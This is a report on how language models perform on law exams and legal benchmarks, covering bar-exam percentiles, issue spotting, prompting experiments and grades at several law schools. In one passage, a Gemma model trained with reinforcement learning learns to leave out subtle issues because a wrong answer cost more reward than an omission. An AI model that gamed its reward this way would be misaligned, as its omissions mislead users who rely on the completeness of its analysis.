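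Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, measured missed issues and wrongly decided issues separately. They asked 12 models to predict the outcomes of Korean court cases and compared each model's reasoning with the issues in the real judgment. In one case, a family claimed on an insurance policy that paid only if a death was sudden, fortuitous and external. One model never listed those conditions, so it could not test them. OpenAI's o3 addressed the issue but misjudged the cause of death because of a misleading paramedic's report. Both kinds of failure made the model much more likely to be wrong about the larger question that depended on the issue.

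### Trained caution

The Minnesota professors suspected that OpenAI's training had discouraged ChatGPT from taking firm positions. Much of GPT-4's writing at Stetson fits that suspicion. Its answers repeatedly ended with the caveat that the outcome would depend on the facts, the contract or the applicable law. Caution may explain why GPT-4 listed equitable conversion without choosing it.

Caution is a poor explanation for the missing rules, however, because a cautious writer listing everything that might matter has good reason to include one more rule. GPT-4 also wasn't always cautious. It twice concluded that Abe's easement was, or appeared to be, valid. The Stetson tests could not show whether caution caused the omissions, because they did not compare versions of a model with different training.

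Lee and colleagues did make such a comparison, with a small Google model called Gemma. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for predicting the court's order, finding the issues and reaching the right conclusion on each. The trained model became more accurate but covered fewer issues, even though the reward included points for coverage. They think it learned to avoid subtle issues because getting one wrong reduced the reward more than leaving it out. This shows that training can make a model miss more issues. It is unknown whether OpenAI's training had that effect on GPT-4.

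### Answering in one pass

GPT-4 also began writing its answer without a separate stage of reasoning. It may have chosen the standard headings in the first few lines and never returned to a detail such as Abe's absence from the sale.

GPT-5's better results fit this explanation, because it can reason before it replies. But Barros and colleagues do not say whether it did so in their tests, and GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4 in many other ways. A fair test would give the same model the same questions with and without reasoning.

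Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, a reasoning stage recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the Wikipedia facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It helped most with rare facts and with questions asked in the less familiar direction. This makes it plausible that GPT-4 had also stored the legal doctrines it failed to raise, but the Stetson researchers did not test that explanation.

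### What later models leave out

Omissions are hard to study because nothing in an answer points to a case or fact that it has left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) contrasts them with false citations, which a lawyer can look up. The only way to find an omission is to redo the work. GPT-4's first answer about the driveway left out the rule about third persons, but it was tidy and mostly true as a general account of easements. A reader who did not already know the rule would have had no reason to look for it.

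Researchers avoid this problem by using rubrics. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers wrote 500 open-ended legal tasks, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 items. The best model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the full set and 0.37 on the hardest half. The second score is low partly because the researchers chose the hardest tasks based on where models scored worst. They found that models often reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning, which is a milder fault than GPT-4's. The overall scores do not separate missed issues from other faults.

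Other studies describe the gaps more closely:

- **Complicated cases.** *PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring answers from a test of legal consultation. Models frequently left out or misjudged key points when a case had several causes or weak evidence.
- **The wrong question.** *LEXam* (2025), a collection of 340 law exams, found many answers to a question close to the one on the paper. When a question asked whether a particular statute applied, models explained which law governed an arbitration agreement instead.
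- **The wrong theory.** *DLawBench* (2026) includes memos that cover many of the facts but place them under the wrong legal theory, such as treating a dispute over a bonus as a claim for unpaid wages. GPT-4 did much the same with Lucy's purchase of number 16.
- **Too much general law.** *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), which tested models on Indian legal exams, reports tangents, stock disclaimers and long restatements of basic principles. It links them to difficulty in spotting the issues and deciding which deserve the space.

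By contrast, *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3 thoroughly covered the issues in a customer's complaint against a hotel. But Claude had far more guidance than Stetson's open questions gave GPT-4. The facts came in a structured legal format, and the task asked for specific items such as the issues in dispute, each side's evidence and the relief that the customer wanted.

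## How could GPT-4 pass the bar exam?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it advertised that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. More than a year later, GPT-4 failed the Stetson property problems and overlooked the main rule in a one-paragraph story about a driveway. These results are easier to reconcile because the top-10-per-cent figure came from a flattering comparison group, and bar questions often tell candidates which issue to discuss.

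### The exam and the experiment

The Uniform Bar Exam takes twelve hours over two days and is worth 400 points. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes it, and each state that uses it sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273. The scores below come from *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), in which Katz, Bommarito and colleagues tested ChatGPT and a preliminary version of GPT-4.

| Part | What candidates do | Points | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
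|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions in six hours | 200 | 75.7% right | 49.2% right |
| Essays | Six questions, 30 minutes each | 120 | 4.2 out of 6 | 3.0 out of 6 |
| Performance test | Two tasks, 90 minutes each | 80 | 4.2 out of 6 | 2.8 out of 6 |

In the performance test, candidates get a memo assigning a task, a file of facts and the law they need, in a small library of statutes and cases. They must rely on that library even if it contradicts what they learned in law school. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on this test than on the essays, because it would have to disregard what it had learned in training. They were somewhat surprised when it did just as well.

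For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used a full-length practice exam of official questions from past years. They sent the questions one at a time, repeated the exam several times and scored the answers with a program. The essays and performance tasks came from the July 2022 exam, but the researchers changed the format, giving GPT-4 the story with one subquestion at a time because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers by comparing them with "good" answers that state bars publish. Other lawyers who marked blinded samples gave marks as high or higher.

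GPT-4 scored 297 points, which would have passed in every state that uses the exam, while ChatGPT's 213 would have failed in all of them. GPT-4 still made mistakes, and its lowest essay marks came on three questions: one about dividing the assets of an invalid trust, one about a federal court's power to hear a case after a new party joins, and one involving the Rule Against Perpetuities, which it also struggled with at Stetson.

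### The 90th percentile of whom?

NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4's percentile only in a footnote citing an online chart. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile fits a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

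Repeat takers make up about 23 per cent of the July group too, so Martínez estimated how first-time takers score. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve, took the average, 287.6, from NCBE data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. For example, if a quarter of first-timers fell below New York's pass mark of 266, that mark would be about 0.67 standard deviations below the average, so one standard deviation would be about 32 points. GPT-4's score, which OpenAI reported as 298, would then be a third of a standard deviation above the average, ahead of about 63 per cent of first-timers. Martínez used the real pass rate and estimated 62 per cent.

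| Compared with | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays and performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time July takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

These percentiles are all approximate, and in another passage Martínez gives the 45th instead of the 48th. The last two rows also depend on his assumptions about the bell curve, but the objection to the February group doesn't depend on them.

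The written parts matter most for issue spotting, but their scores are the least reliable. Official graders have a detailed point sheet for each question, take special training and mark 30 practice essays to check that they agree. Katz and colleagues describe no rubric and no training in bar grading, and they did not mark blind at first. The "good" answers were a poor substitute for a rubric because Maryland's bar examiners describe theirs as neither average nor necessarily perfect, so it is unclear what mark an answer of the same quality should get. Martínez calculates that if the written score was nine points too high, GPT-4's percentile on those parts would fall from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time test takers.

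GPT-4 does seem to have passed. Martínez ran it on the multiple-choice questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original result. GPT-4 scored about 158 points on that part, so it needed 112 of the 200 points for written work to reach 270, the most common pass mark. Katz and colleagues had given its written work 140 points.

On these figures, GPT-4 was a middling candidate that did well on multiple choice and wrote below-average essays. This is much easier to reconcile with its performance at Stetson, although a middling candidate would probably still have spotted some of the issues GPT-4 missed there.

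### Questions that name the issue

Barros and colleagues also ran many of the same bar questions through GPT-4, and agree that it did fairly well on them. They think it did so because the questions are full of cues. Their main example among the essays is the July 2022 question on evidence. In it, a man is accused of shooting a fellow gang member, and three lettered passages set out what a detective, a former gang leader and the victim would say at trial.

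A law school exam might have stopped there and told students to discuss the issues. The bar question also lists the defence lawyer's three objections: that the detective's evidence is improper expert testimony, that the evidence about the defendant's tattoo is inadmissible character evidence, and that the victim's account of the motive is irrelevant. Each objection corresponds to one passage of the story. The candidate has to say how the judge should rule on each one and why, which in the researchers' view involves no issue spotting.

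They make the same argument about the rest of the exam. In a multiple-choice question about whether a court has power over an out-of-state defendant, the story describes a challenge to that power, and the four options give possible reasons for accepting or rejecting it. In the performance test, a memo gives the topic, and an expert has already collected the relevant law. Barros knows these questions well because, as he discloses, he sits on the committee that drafts them.

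The evidence essay does involve some issue spotting. A full answer on the tattoo also has to discuss Rule 403, which the question never mentions and which lets a judge exclude evidence that is far more prejudicial than useful. Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 raised the rule and ChatGPT did not. *The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)*, an article in NCBE's magazine *The Bar Examiner*, lists identifying the legal issues in a story first among the purposes of the essay part. Still, going from "character evidence" to a related rule of evidence is a much shorter step than going from a blocked driveway to the rule against reservations in third persons.

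ChatGPT's results also limit how much of GPT-4's pass the cues can explain. ChatGPT answered the same essay questions, with the same objections spelled out, and averaged 3.0, below the 4 that most states treat as a pass. A model needs enough legal knowledge to benefit from the cues.

Barros and colleagues' evidence that cues matter comes from the property problems, where they changed the wording. They infer that the bar exam works the same way, but they did not run the most direct test, which would be to remove the cues from the bar questions. For example, they could have deleted the three objections from the evidence essay and asked GPT-4 to discuss the testimony.

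### Other explanations

GPT-4 may have done well partly because the bar exam covers general American law rather than the law of any one state, and its training data probably contains a great deal about that law. One comparison suggests that the choice of questions also matters. GPT-4 got 79.7 per cent of the bar's property questions right, but only 55 per cent of Stetson's. Both sets were multiple choice, so having answers to choose from does not explain the difference. Barros and colleagues say that the Stetson questions lacked the helpful structure of the bar's. The Stetson questions may also have covered less common rules, or simply been harder. Bar candidates averaged 65 per cent on property, but there is no student average for the Stetson questions.

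GPT-4's training data may have included some bar exam questions. NCBE sells the multiple-choice questions, and many state bars post the essays online with sample answers. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI describes the training data only as public data and data licensed from other companies. GPT-4's scores ranged from 61 per cent in civil procedure to 88 per cent in contracts, which doesn't look like the result of memorising the answer key. But training on some of the questions could still have helped, and it would have helped less with a professor's own exam.

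**Lenient grading.** This may have raised the essay and performance scores. It cannot explain the multiple-choice result, which a program scored and Martínez replicated.

The bar exam applies a different standard from the Stetson study. About four in five first-time candidates pass the bar, so passing may mean only doing better than the weakest fifth. The Stetson researchers failed GPT-4's answers because each one missed a central issue. A candidate could write several essays like that and still pass the bar with a high enough multiple-choice score, because the exam generally has no minimum score for each part.

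These explanations could all be true, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. The cue explanation has the best support, though from a different exam. The evidence for the others is indirect.

### The NextGen exam

NCBE is now replacing the exam that GPT-4 passed. It scheduled the new version to start in ten jurisdictions in July 2026 and to replace the old one completely from July 2028 (NCBE, *Official Examinees' Guide to the NextGen UBE*, 2025). Washington State had to cancel its first sitting because of hardware and configuration problems, and held a makeup exam for 171 candidates on 3 September (Hill, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, 2026).

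The NextGen exam takes nine hours and drops the separate essays. Multiple-choice questions count for 49 per cent of the score and performance tasks for 30 per cent. The other 21 per cent comes from integrated question sets, in which candidates answer several short questions about one client's problem, often with some of the law supplied.

The exam officially tests issue spotting. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025) lists "issue spotting and analysis" among the skills covered, and the first task is to identify which legal concepts are likely to affect the outcome of a matter. For many topics, candidates who are given no legal materials need to know only enough to recognise that the topic is at issue.

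The sample questions give candidates more help than that suggests. In one from NCBE's *About the Multiple-Choice Questions*, a client finds that his neighbour has built a fence on his land, behind some trees, and doesn't know when it was built. Candidates must choose the two most important topics to research from a list of six, which includes conversion and negligence. The answers are trespass and adverse possession. The story names neither, so the question does test whether candidates can connect facts with law, but they only have to recognise the right topics in the list.

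The integrated sets often give candidates the issue. In the flooded-apartment example from NCBE's *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets*, candidates read a tenant's story and an extract from a housing statute. In one question, they must list two facts showing that the landlord broke the duty in a particular subsection. In another, they are given the theory for making the property manager personally liable for the company's debts and must again list two supporting facts. These questions test application, which was also a weakness of the early models, but candidates do not have to find the claim themselves.

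Arrington (2025), a law librarian at Texas Tech University, reviewed earlier sample questions in *Will the NextGen Bar Truly Test Legal Research?*. She complained that the supposed research questions really tested whether candidates could pick out the relevant doctrines, which makes them more useful for measuring issue spotting. She also described a question requiring candidates to list two claims they could bring for a client. This is much closer to a law school issue-spotter because it offers no options. In another set, candidates had to find five mistakes in a draft complaint, which also requires noticing something nobody has pointed out, although they know how many mistakes to look for.

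A chatbot that passed the NextGen exam would therefore have shown some ability to recognise issues, mostly when given a list or a statute. There are few sample questions, and the live ones may differ. Testing a chatbot on the new exam could at least avoid some of the grading problems that Martínez found, because NCBE now gives graders in every jurisdiction the same detailed rubrics and has two people mark each written answer.

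## Did detailed prompts and course materials help?

Detailed prompts and legal materials helped in an experiment at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Five AI answers to a criminal law exam written with this help beat 39.9 per cent of the students on average, while five written from the exam question alone beat 4.3 per cent. But marks for the prompted answers ranged from 50 to 78 per cent, and the experiment was too small to show which part of the help made the difference.

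Armin Alimardani, the lecturer in charge of the course, ran the experiment in the second semester of 2023 to test whether OpenAI's claim about the bar exam would hold up on an Australian law exam. He published the results in *Generative artificial intelligence vs. law students* (2024). They are now out of date, because newer models such as o3 have done far better on law exams.

### Ten extra exam booklets

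In the University of Wollongong's *I got generative AI to attempt an undergraduate law exam*, Alimardani describes a three-hour supervised exam that 225 students took. The first section was a case study in which students had to evaluate the criminal offences and the likelihood of a successful prosecution. The second had a short essay and a set of short-answer questions. The case study is the part most like an issue-spotter, although students already knew from its wording to look for crimes.

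Alimardani and a research assistant copied ten AI answers by hand into official exam booklets, under invented names and student numbers. He mixed them with the students' papers, and each of five tutors unknowingly marked two. This was better blinding than Minnesota's, where the graders knew to expect a chatbot's exam. No tutor at Wollongong suspected anything. Three of them admitted that they would have missed the AI papers even if the exam had been online, according to the University of Wollongong's *What happens when law students go head-to-head with GenAI?*

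For five of the papers, Alimardani pasted in only the exam question, to imitate a student making the least possible effort. For the other five he used prompt engineering, which means wording and organising a prompt to get a better answer. He gave the models specific instructions on how to put an answer together, along with lecture transcripts and slides, as InnovationAus' *Aussie study casts doubt on OpenAI benchmarks* reported. Choi's generic prompts at Minnesota had included almost nothing from the courses.

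Supplying Australian law made sense. GPT-4 scored more than 50 per cent when the law firm Allens tested it on Australian legal questions, but it fell short of what the firm expects of a mid-level associate. The firm suggested that GPT-4 may have done better on the American bar exam because it had learned from the many study guides and model answers written for that exam.

### A bare pass or better

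| Papers | Marks | Students beaten, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five with no added prompting | Two barely passed and three failed | 4.3% |
| Five with detailed prompts and materials | 50%, 51.7%, 60%, 73.3% and 78% | 39.9% |

The five prompted papers averaged 62.6 per cent, about two marks out of 60 below the student average of 66.2 per cent. The pass mark was 50 per cent. Two of the prompted papers beat the student average, but no AI paper outscored 90 per cent of the class.

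InnovationAus names the models as GPT-3, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. "GPT-3" here is probably GPT-3.5, the model in the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Bard wrote one of the unprompted papers and got the lowest mark of all, 17 out of 60. OpenAI's models wrote the other four. One GPT-3 paper and one GPT-4 paper failed, and the other two passed, so using the newer model did not guarantee a pass. Alimardani concluded that the same model, given the same prompt, could write answers of quite different quality.

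### Good essays and thin analysis

The AI papers scored below the student average on the questions that called for detailed legal and critical analysis, but all ten did better than the students on the essay and the open-ended questions. Bard's paper, for example, finished 23 marks behind the average student despite being ahead on the essay, so it must have fallen a few more than 23 marks behind on the rest of the exam. Most of that loss presumably came from the case study.

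Alimardani explains this in Corby (2024), *University of Wollongong law students challenge AI in new study*, by saying that essays and short-answer questions "are not that complicated". Another reason may be that the topic is given in an essay question. ChatGPT had also done best on essays in Hong Kong.

An invented case shows what a marker means by in-depth analysis:

> Late at night, Ray follows Anna out of a pub, shouting at her. He stops four metres away and reaches into his jacket. Anna throws a bottle, which cuts Ray's forehead. A splinter of glass injures Leo, who is sitting on a wall nearby. Ray was reaching for his phone. The pub door behind Anna was open. Discuss Anna's criminal liability.

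One issue is self-defence. In New South Wales, Wollongong's state, a person acts in self-defence if she believes she needs to do what she does to protect herself, and it is a reasonable response to the situation as she sees it. A thin answer states that rule and continues: "Anna believed she was in danger and her response was reasonable, so she acted in self-defence." Every sentence is relevant, but the answer only repeats the two parts of the rule with Anna's name in them.

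A strong answer explains why each part is or isn't met. Ray's hand in his jacket supports Anna's belief that he had a weapon. It does not matter that he was reaching for a phone, because she is judged on the situation as she saw it. It is harder to decide whether using the bottle was a reasonable response. The prosecution would argue that Ray had stopped four metres away and that Anna could have stepped back inside. The defence would reply that he had followed her in the dark and that she had only a second or two to decide.

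The standard is ordinary for criminal law exams in the state. The Legal Profession Admission Board's *02 Criminal Law & Procedure Examiner's Comments, September 2025* (2025) told candidates in another exam that they had to explain how and why the facts satisfied an element of an offence, not just conclude that they did. Average answers found most of the issues but applied the law only to a limited extent, while the very good ones also weighed the competing arguments. The examiners advised candidates to spend their time on the most contentious points rather than reciting undisputed ones.

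The ten AI papers invented no legal principles, but Alimardani found them less comprehensive than he had expected. It seemed to him that the developers had tuned the models to give less detail as a precaution. The Minnesota professors suspected something similar, but neither study tested the idea. A simpler explanation for the papers written without detailed prompts may be that the prompt didn't ask for a long answer or for arguments on both sides.

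The five papers written without course materials contained no invented law either, so the materials cannot have raised marks by preventing it. They may have helped by supplying the right authorities and more detail about each rule.

### How much ten papers can show

Luck could account for part of the gap between the groups. All five prompted papers passed, compared with two of the five unprompted papers. If prompting had no effect on passing, a result this favourable to it would still occur about one time in twelve. The marks are somewhat stronger evidence that prompting helped, since two prompted papers beat the student average, while the best unprompted paper beat only 14.7 per cent of the class. But the weakest prompted paper scored exactly 50 per cent, no better than the unprompted papers that narrowly passed.

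Alimardani estimated that a student who simply copied the question into an OpenAI model would have a 50 per cent chance of passing. He based this on four papers, two of which passed, and called it a small sample. That result is compatible with a true chance of anything from about 7 to 93 per cent.

Other differences between the papers could also have affected the marks. Only one tutor marked each AI paper, so a strict or generous tutor could have shifted the marks of two of the ten. Bard's 17 lowers the unprompted group's average, and that mark may be due more to Bard than to the lack of a prompt. All ten papers also answered the same exam, and results might differ on another, since ChatGPT's grades at Minnesota had varied a good deal from course to course.

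A later study, *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), used the same method on a larger scale, mixing hand-copied ChatGPT answers in with the students' scripts. It collected eight responses to every question and used the first five complete ones, which gave 40 scripts and showed how much the answers varied. It put the same prompt before each question and warned that even this innocuous-looking text might have affected the answers in unintended ways. The Wollongong prompts went much further, combining instructions with course materials, and five papers are too few to separate the effects of the two.

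Alimardani was also a consultant to OpenAI, according to the university's press release. This could have led him to favour the company's models, but his results contradicted its best-known claim about law exams, and the tutors who marked the answers did not know about the experiment. His role in the course may matter more, because he prepared the exam before producing the AI answers and so chose the instructions knowing what a good answer should contain. A student writing the same kind of prompt before seeing the exam would not know this, so the 39.9 per cent may overstate what such a student could achieve.

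### The issue that nobody put in the prompt

Instructions can improve how a model applies the law to the facts, because the same instruction works for almost any issue. Suppose the prompt for Anna's case says: "Take each element of each offence and defence in turn. Say which facts support it, which facts count against it, and which side has the better argument." A model that follows this will have to discuss Ray's hand, the four metres and the open door. The person who wrote the instruction doesn't need to know anything about self-defence. Lecture notes add the local version of the rule, so the model doesn't have to rely on the mixture of English, American and Australian law in its training data.

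Neither addition points to Leo. His injury raises a separate issue, whether Anna was reckless about hurting a bystander, and a model that treats the problem as a fight between two people may write a full and balanced analysis of self-defence without mentioning him. The prompt-writer can ask about Leo only if she has already spotted the issue herself.

Detailed prompts and course materials can narrow this gap. An instruction to consider every person who was hurt would lead the model to Leo even if the prompt's writer had overlooked him, but a checklist covers only the kinds of issue its writer thought of in advance. Course materials help in a similar way, because a semester's slides name nearly every doctrine the exam could test, including recklessness. That is a much weaker cue than naming the doctrine in the question, since the model still has to connect one splinter of glass with one topic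 out of dozens. The *LexIssue* tests, in which a short list of candidate issues helped and general guidance did not, are consistent with this. Course materials help most in a course exam, because a client's problem doesn't come with slides.

The legal materials given to a chatbot can also have gaps. Alimardani and Jane (2025), in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All*, describe a GPT-4 tutoring chatbot that they built for criminal law classes at Wollongong in the same semester. They gave it an answer guide on joint criminal enterprise, the doctrine that makes people who agree to commit a crime together responsible for each other's acts. The doctrine comes from court decisions, but they forgot to say so in the guide. When a student wrongly named the Crimes Act as the source, the chatbot called that a good start. They knew the law but had not foreseen the question.

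They recommend using a language model as a reasoning tool rather than a store of knowledge. They think that giving it the relevant content reduced the risk that it would invent law, but they had more trouble getting it to follow instructions. GPT-4 sometimes skipped a step in the sequence of elements, law and argument from the facts that the instructions and answer guide set out. In an undated test at University College Cork in Ireland, ChatGPT also wrote a fluent law essay without the critical analysis that the prompt asked for, and its arguments lacked substance.

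Newer legal software uses retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of legal sources and adds what it finds to the prompt. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes a trial with 127 law students in which one such tool, Vincent AI, gave satisfactory but imperfect results. Such a tool saves the user from having to find the law on self-defence, but if neither the user nor the model has noticed Leo, it may not search for the law on injured bystanders.

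## Do newer models still have these weaknesses?

Newer models find far more of the issues than the first ChatGPT did, at least on American law school exams. At the University of Maryland, OpenAI's o3 earned the top grade on three of eight finals in spring 2025, which it could hardly have done if it had missed most of the issues. GPT-5.5 did about as well a year later, and the professors who graded it asked whether progress had stopped. Outside the United States, examiners who marked other 2025 models still complained that the answers strayed from the question or addressed the wrong issue.

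### Three rounds at Maryland

Maryland law professors have given their own final exams to three OpenAI models and compared the answers with their students' grade curve. The "effort" setting controls how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers.

| Model | Exams | Effort | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Around the end of 2023 | None | From B+ down to D |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | High | Three A+, one A, one A-, two B+, one B |
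| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Extra high | Two A+, five in the A and A- range, one B+ |

The jump in grades came between the first two rounds. o3's worst grade was one step below the best that GPT-4-turbo would have received three semesters earlier. One of the A-range grades was an A in Tax (TaxProf Blog, *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*). Tax had been one of ChatGPT's worst subjects at Minnesota, though that exam involved a lot of arithmetic. Above the Law (2025) quoted a Reuters report that concluded the newest models could ace most law school finals.

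The evidence about issue spotting is indirect, because the professors published grades and did not count the issues that each answer found. It is still fairly strong, because an answer with gaps like those in the essay that discussed only Petra's slippery floor would not earn a top grade on a curve unless the students missed the same issues or the questions named them. GPT-5's answers to the Stetson property questions also suggest improvement. It found the main issues without a cue, though it missed one of them on a second attempt.

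The grading in 2025 was probably not fully blind. For the next round, the professors planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the school's exam software "so that we can grade it truly blindly", which suggests that in 2025 they knew or could tell which answers were o3's. A professor's opinion of chatbots could have moved a grade up or down a step, but it is unlikely to have turned a D into an A+.

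### Why o3 got its lowest grades

The professors found simple causes for two of o3's three lowest grades. The B was in Administrative Law, the law of government agencies. For forty years, a central rule of that subject was that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The rule came from the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, which the Court overruled in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. o3 missed this change because its training data did not include the new decision.

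This fault differs from GPT-4's at Stetson. A model with outdated knowledge can spot that the facts raise a question about an agency's powers and still lose the points for the rule, and for any application that relies on it. Pasting the new case into the prompt would fix the problem, but only a user who knows that the law has changed would think to do so.

One of the two B+ grades was in Secured Transactions, the law of loans backed by collateral. The professors had mistakenly left a key part of that exam's instructions out of the prompt. They gave no such explanation for the other B+.

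They planned to remove both causes in the next experiment by giving the model all the instructions and any recent cases. They also meant to supply the syllabus or a list of the cases covered, so that the answers stayed within the course. ChatGPT had lost marks at Minnesota for raising topics the class had never studied. Finally, they would tell the model to make an occasional spelling mistake, as hurried students do.

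#### Seventy thousand words of notes

For one exam, the professors also had o3 answer a second time with the instructor's complete class notes, about 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse. They think the length of the notes was the cause, because models can perform worse with longer prompts.

At Wollongong, papers written with course materials did better than those without. But the prompts with course materials also contained detailed instructions, and the models were much weaker than o3 and had more to gain from a set of slides. The Maryland result comes from a single exam, and o3's grade might have dropped slightly on a second attempt even without the notes.

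Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested the value of extra material on a larger scale in *GPBam*, using 81 practice cases from a University of Passau course that prepares students for Germany's state law exam. The case descriptions average 924 words and mention about four legal provisions each, whereas the sample solutions average 7,080 words and cite 52. A case typically raises eight topics spread over twelve law books. Models therefore have to identify nearly all the applicable law themselves, which is much of what issue spotting involves.

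Without help, 32 models scored between 4.81 and 76.42 out of 100. The researchers then gave seven of them statutes that a search program had picked for each case. No model gained more than 4.1 points, and three of the seven showed no gain beyond what chance could explain. This was partly because even the best search found only about a quarter of the provisions cited in the reference solutions.

The researchers also supplied the statutes cited in the model solution. This long list of cues raised scores by only 2 to 6 points. A language model that is told which provisions matter must still connect each one to the right fact and argue the point, and most of the marks seem to be for that work.

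Essay scores correlated strongly with how accurately a model could recite statutes from memory. This may mean that knowledge learned in training helps more than knowledge pasted into a prompt, or only that stronger models are better at both reciting statutes and writing essays. Three language models graded the essays, so the size of the effects is less certain than their direction.

### What the reasoning stage adds

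The Maryland grades cannot show how much of o3's improvement came from reasoning, because o3 differs from GPT-4-turbo in many other ways. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, ran a cleaner test by giving one model the same questions with its reasoning on and then off, using the admission test for American law schools.

The LSAT is a multiple-choice test that requires no legal knowledge. Its logical reasoning questions might ask what an argument takes for granted. Ku used the 77 questions from an April 2025 sitting, too recent to be in any of the eight models' training data. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 correctly. GPT-5 missed one, which still earns the top score of 180. GPT-4 had scored 163 in 2023, better than about 88 per cent of test takers.

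Ku could switch the reasoning off only in GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both answered 76 questions correctly with reasoning on, but with it off GPT-5 got 72 and Claude got 70. On 1,037 older questions, switching it off raised GPT-5's mistakes from about 12 to 47 and Claude's from about 22 to 48. Most of the extra mistakes were in logical reasoning. Claude's reading comprehension hardly changed.

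Ku found that little else mattered. The models did about as well when given only the question as when told to act as an expert LSAT teacher and work through each option. When a leading model got a question wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. On open legal questions, wording and chance have mattered much more, as the Stetson tests showed. A reasoning stage was not enough by itself. Two small models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning produced full chains of thought in the same format but got fewer than two-thirds of the questions right.

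LSAT results show that a reasoning stage prevents errors of inference, which is relevant to the application step of IRAC. But because the LSAT supplies five possible answers to each question, the results cannot show whether the same stage would lead a model to notice the doctor's advice in Petra's story.

The exam questions in *LegalScope* are closer to those set in law schools, though most come from bar exams rather than professors' issue-spotters. Han and colleagues tested 28 model versions on 861 questions from the United States, China, Britain and Australia. GPT-5.5 at high effort scored highest, with 88.0 out of 100, compared with 79.7 at medium effort. Human reviewers found a similar gap when they marked a sample of 80 questions, with scores of 85.0 and 75.9.

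Extra effort made almost no difference on the benchmark's other task, analysing real Chinese cases. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 at high effort and 91.0 at medium, and practising lawyers slightly preferred the medium answers. The prompts for this task already named the issue. Reasoning may help most when a model has to find the issue itself, but this is only a guess, because the two tasks also differ in language, length and scoring.

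### Has progress stopped?

In spring 2026 the Maryland professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, at an effort setting that o3 never had. They judged the model good but far from superhuman. TaxProf Blog lists the grades as two A+s, three As, two As and a B+. Because the As appear as two separate groups, one group was presumably A-minuses that lost their minus signs. The group of two As includes Tax.

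Whether GPT-5.5 did better than o3 depends on how the grades are counted. If an A+ is worth 4.33 points, an A 4 and an A- 3.67, o3 averaged about 3.8 and GPT-5.5 about 3.9, whichever group had the minus signs. But o3 had one more A+, and leaving out its two excused exams raises its average to 4.0, above GPT-5.5's.

The professors prefer the comparison that leaves out o3's worst grades, and they conclude that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse. They think this apparent plateau makes theoretical sense and may match the trend on other legal tests. They also concede that it may be noise in a small sample, and that new advances could start the grades rising again. Their reasons for leaving out those grades are good, but removing only one model's worst grades always favors that model, and GPT-5.5's B+ might have its own explanation.

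Eight exams are too few to measure the change precisely. Judging by how much grades varied within each year, the true change could be anything from a fall of about a third of a grade point to a rise of about 0.6. The grades are also imprecise, because law professors often disagree about what grade an essay deserves. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, a single professor's grades had a reliability of only .58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the other graders.

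The exams and the students were different, too. Professors write new finals each year and grade each class on its own curve. If the students of 2026 wrote better answers than those of 2025, perhaps because they had studied with chatbots, GPT-5.5 would have needed a better answer than o3's to get the same grade.

Grades also stop at A+, so an answer slightly better than the best student's gets the same grade as one that is vastly better, and a curve could never have shown a model to be superhuman. But this limit is only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.5 got an A+ on only two exams and had room to improve on the other six.

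#### Tests that keep the questions the same

Benchmarks avoid one of these problems by giving every model the same questions. In Han and colleagues' exam scores, Google's Flash models, its faster and cheaper line, made a large gain and then a small one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.9, Gemini 3 Flash 84.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 85.2. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show no upward trend, with 75.8 for R1, from early 2025, and 73.7 for the much later V4-Pro. Both series fit a plateau, but GPT-5.5 gained more than eight points from extra effort alone, so the questions were still hard enough to separate good models from better ones.

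The leading models also have similar scores on LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks. As of 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56 per cent, its successor Fable 5.1 second with 88.51 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30. A Gemini model from February 2026 was fourth, so eight months of new models had raised scores very little.

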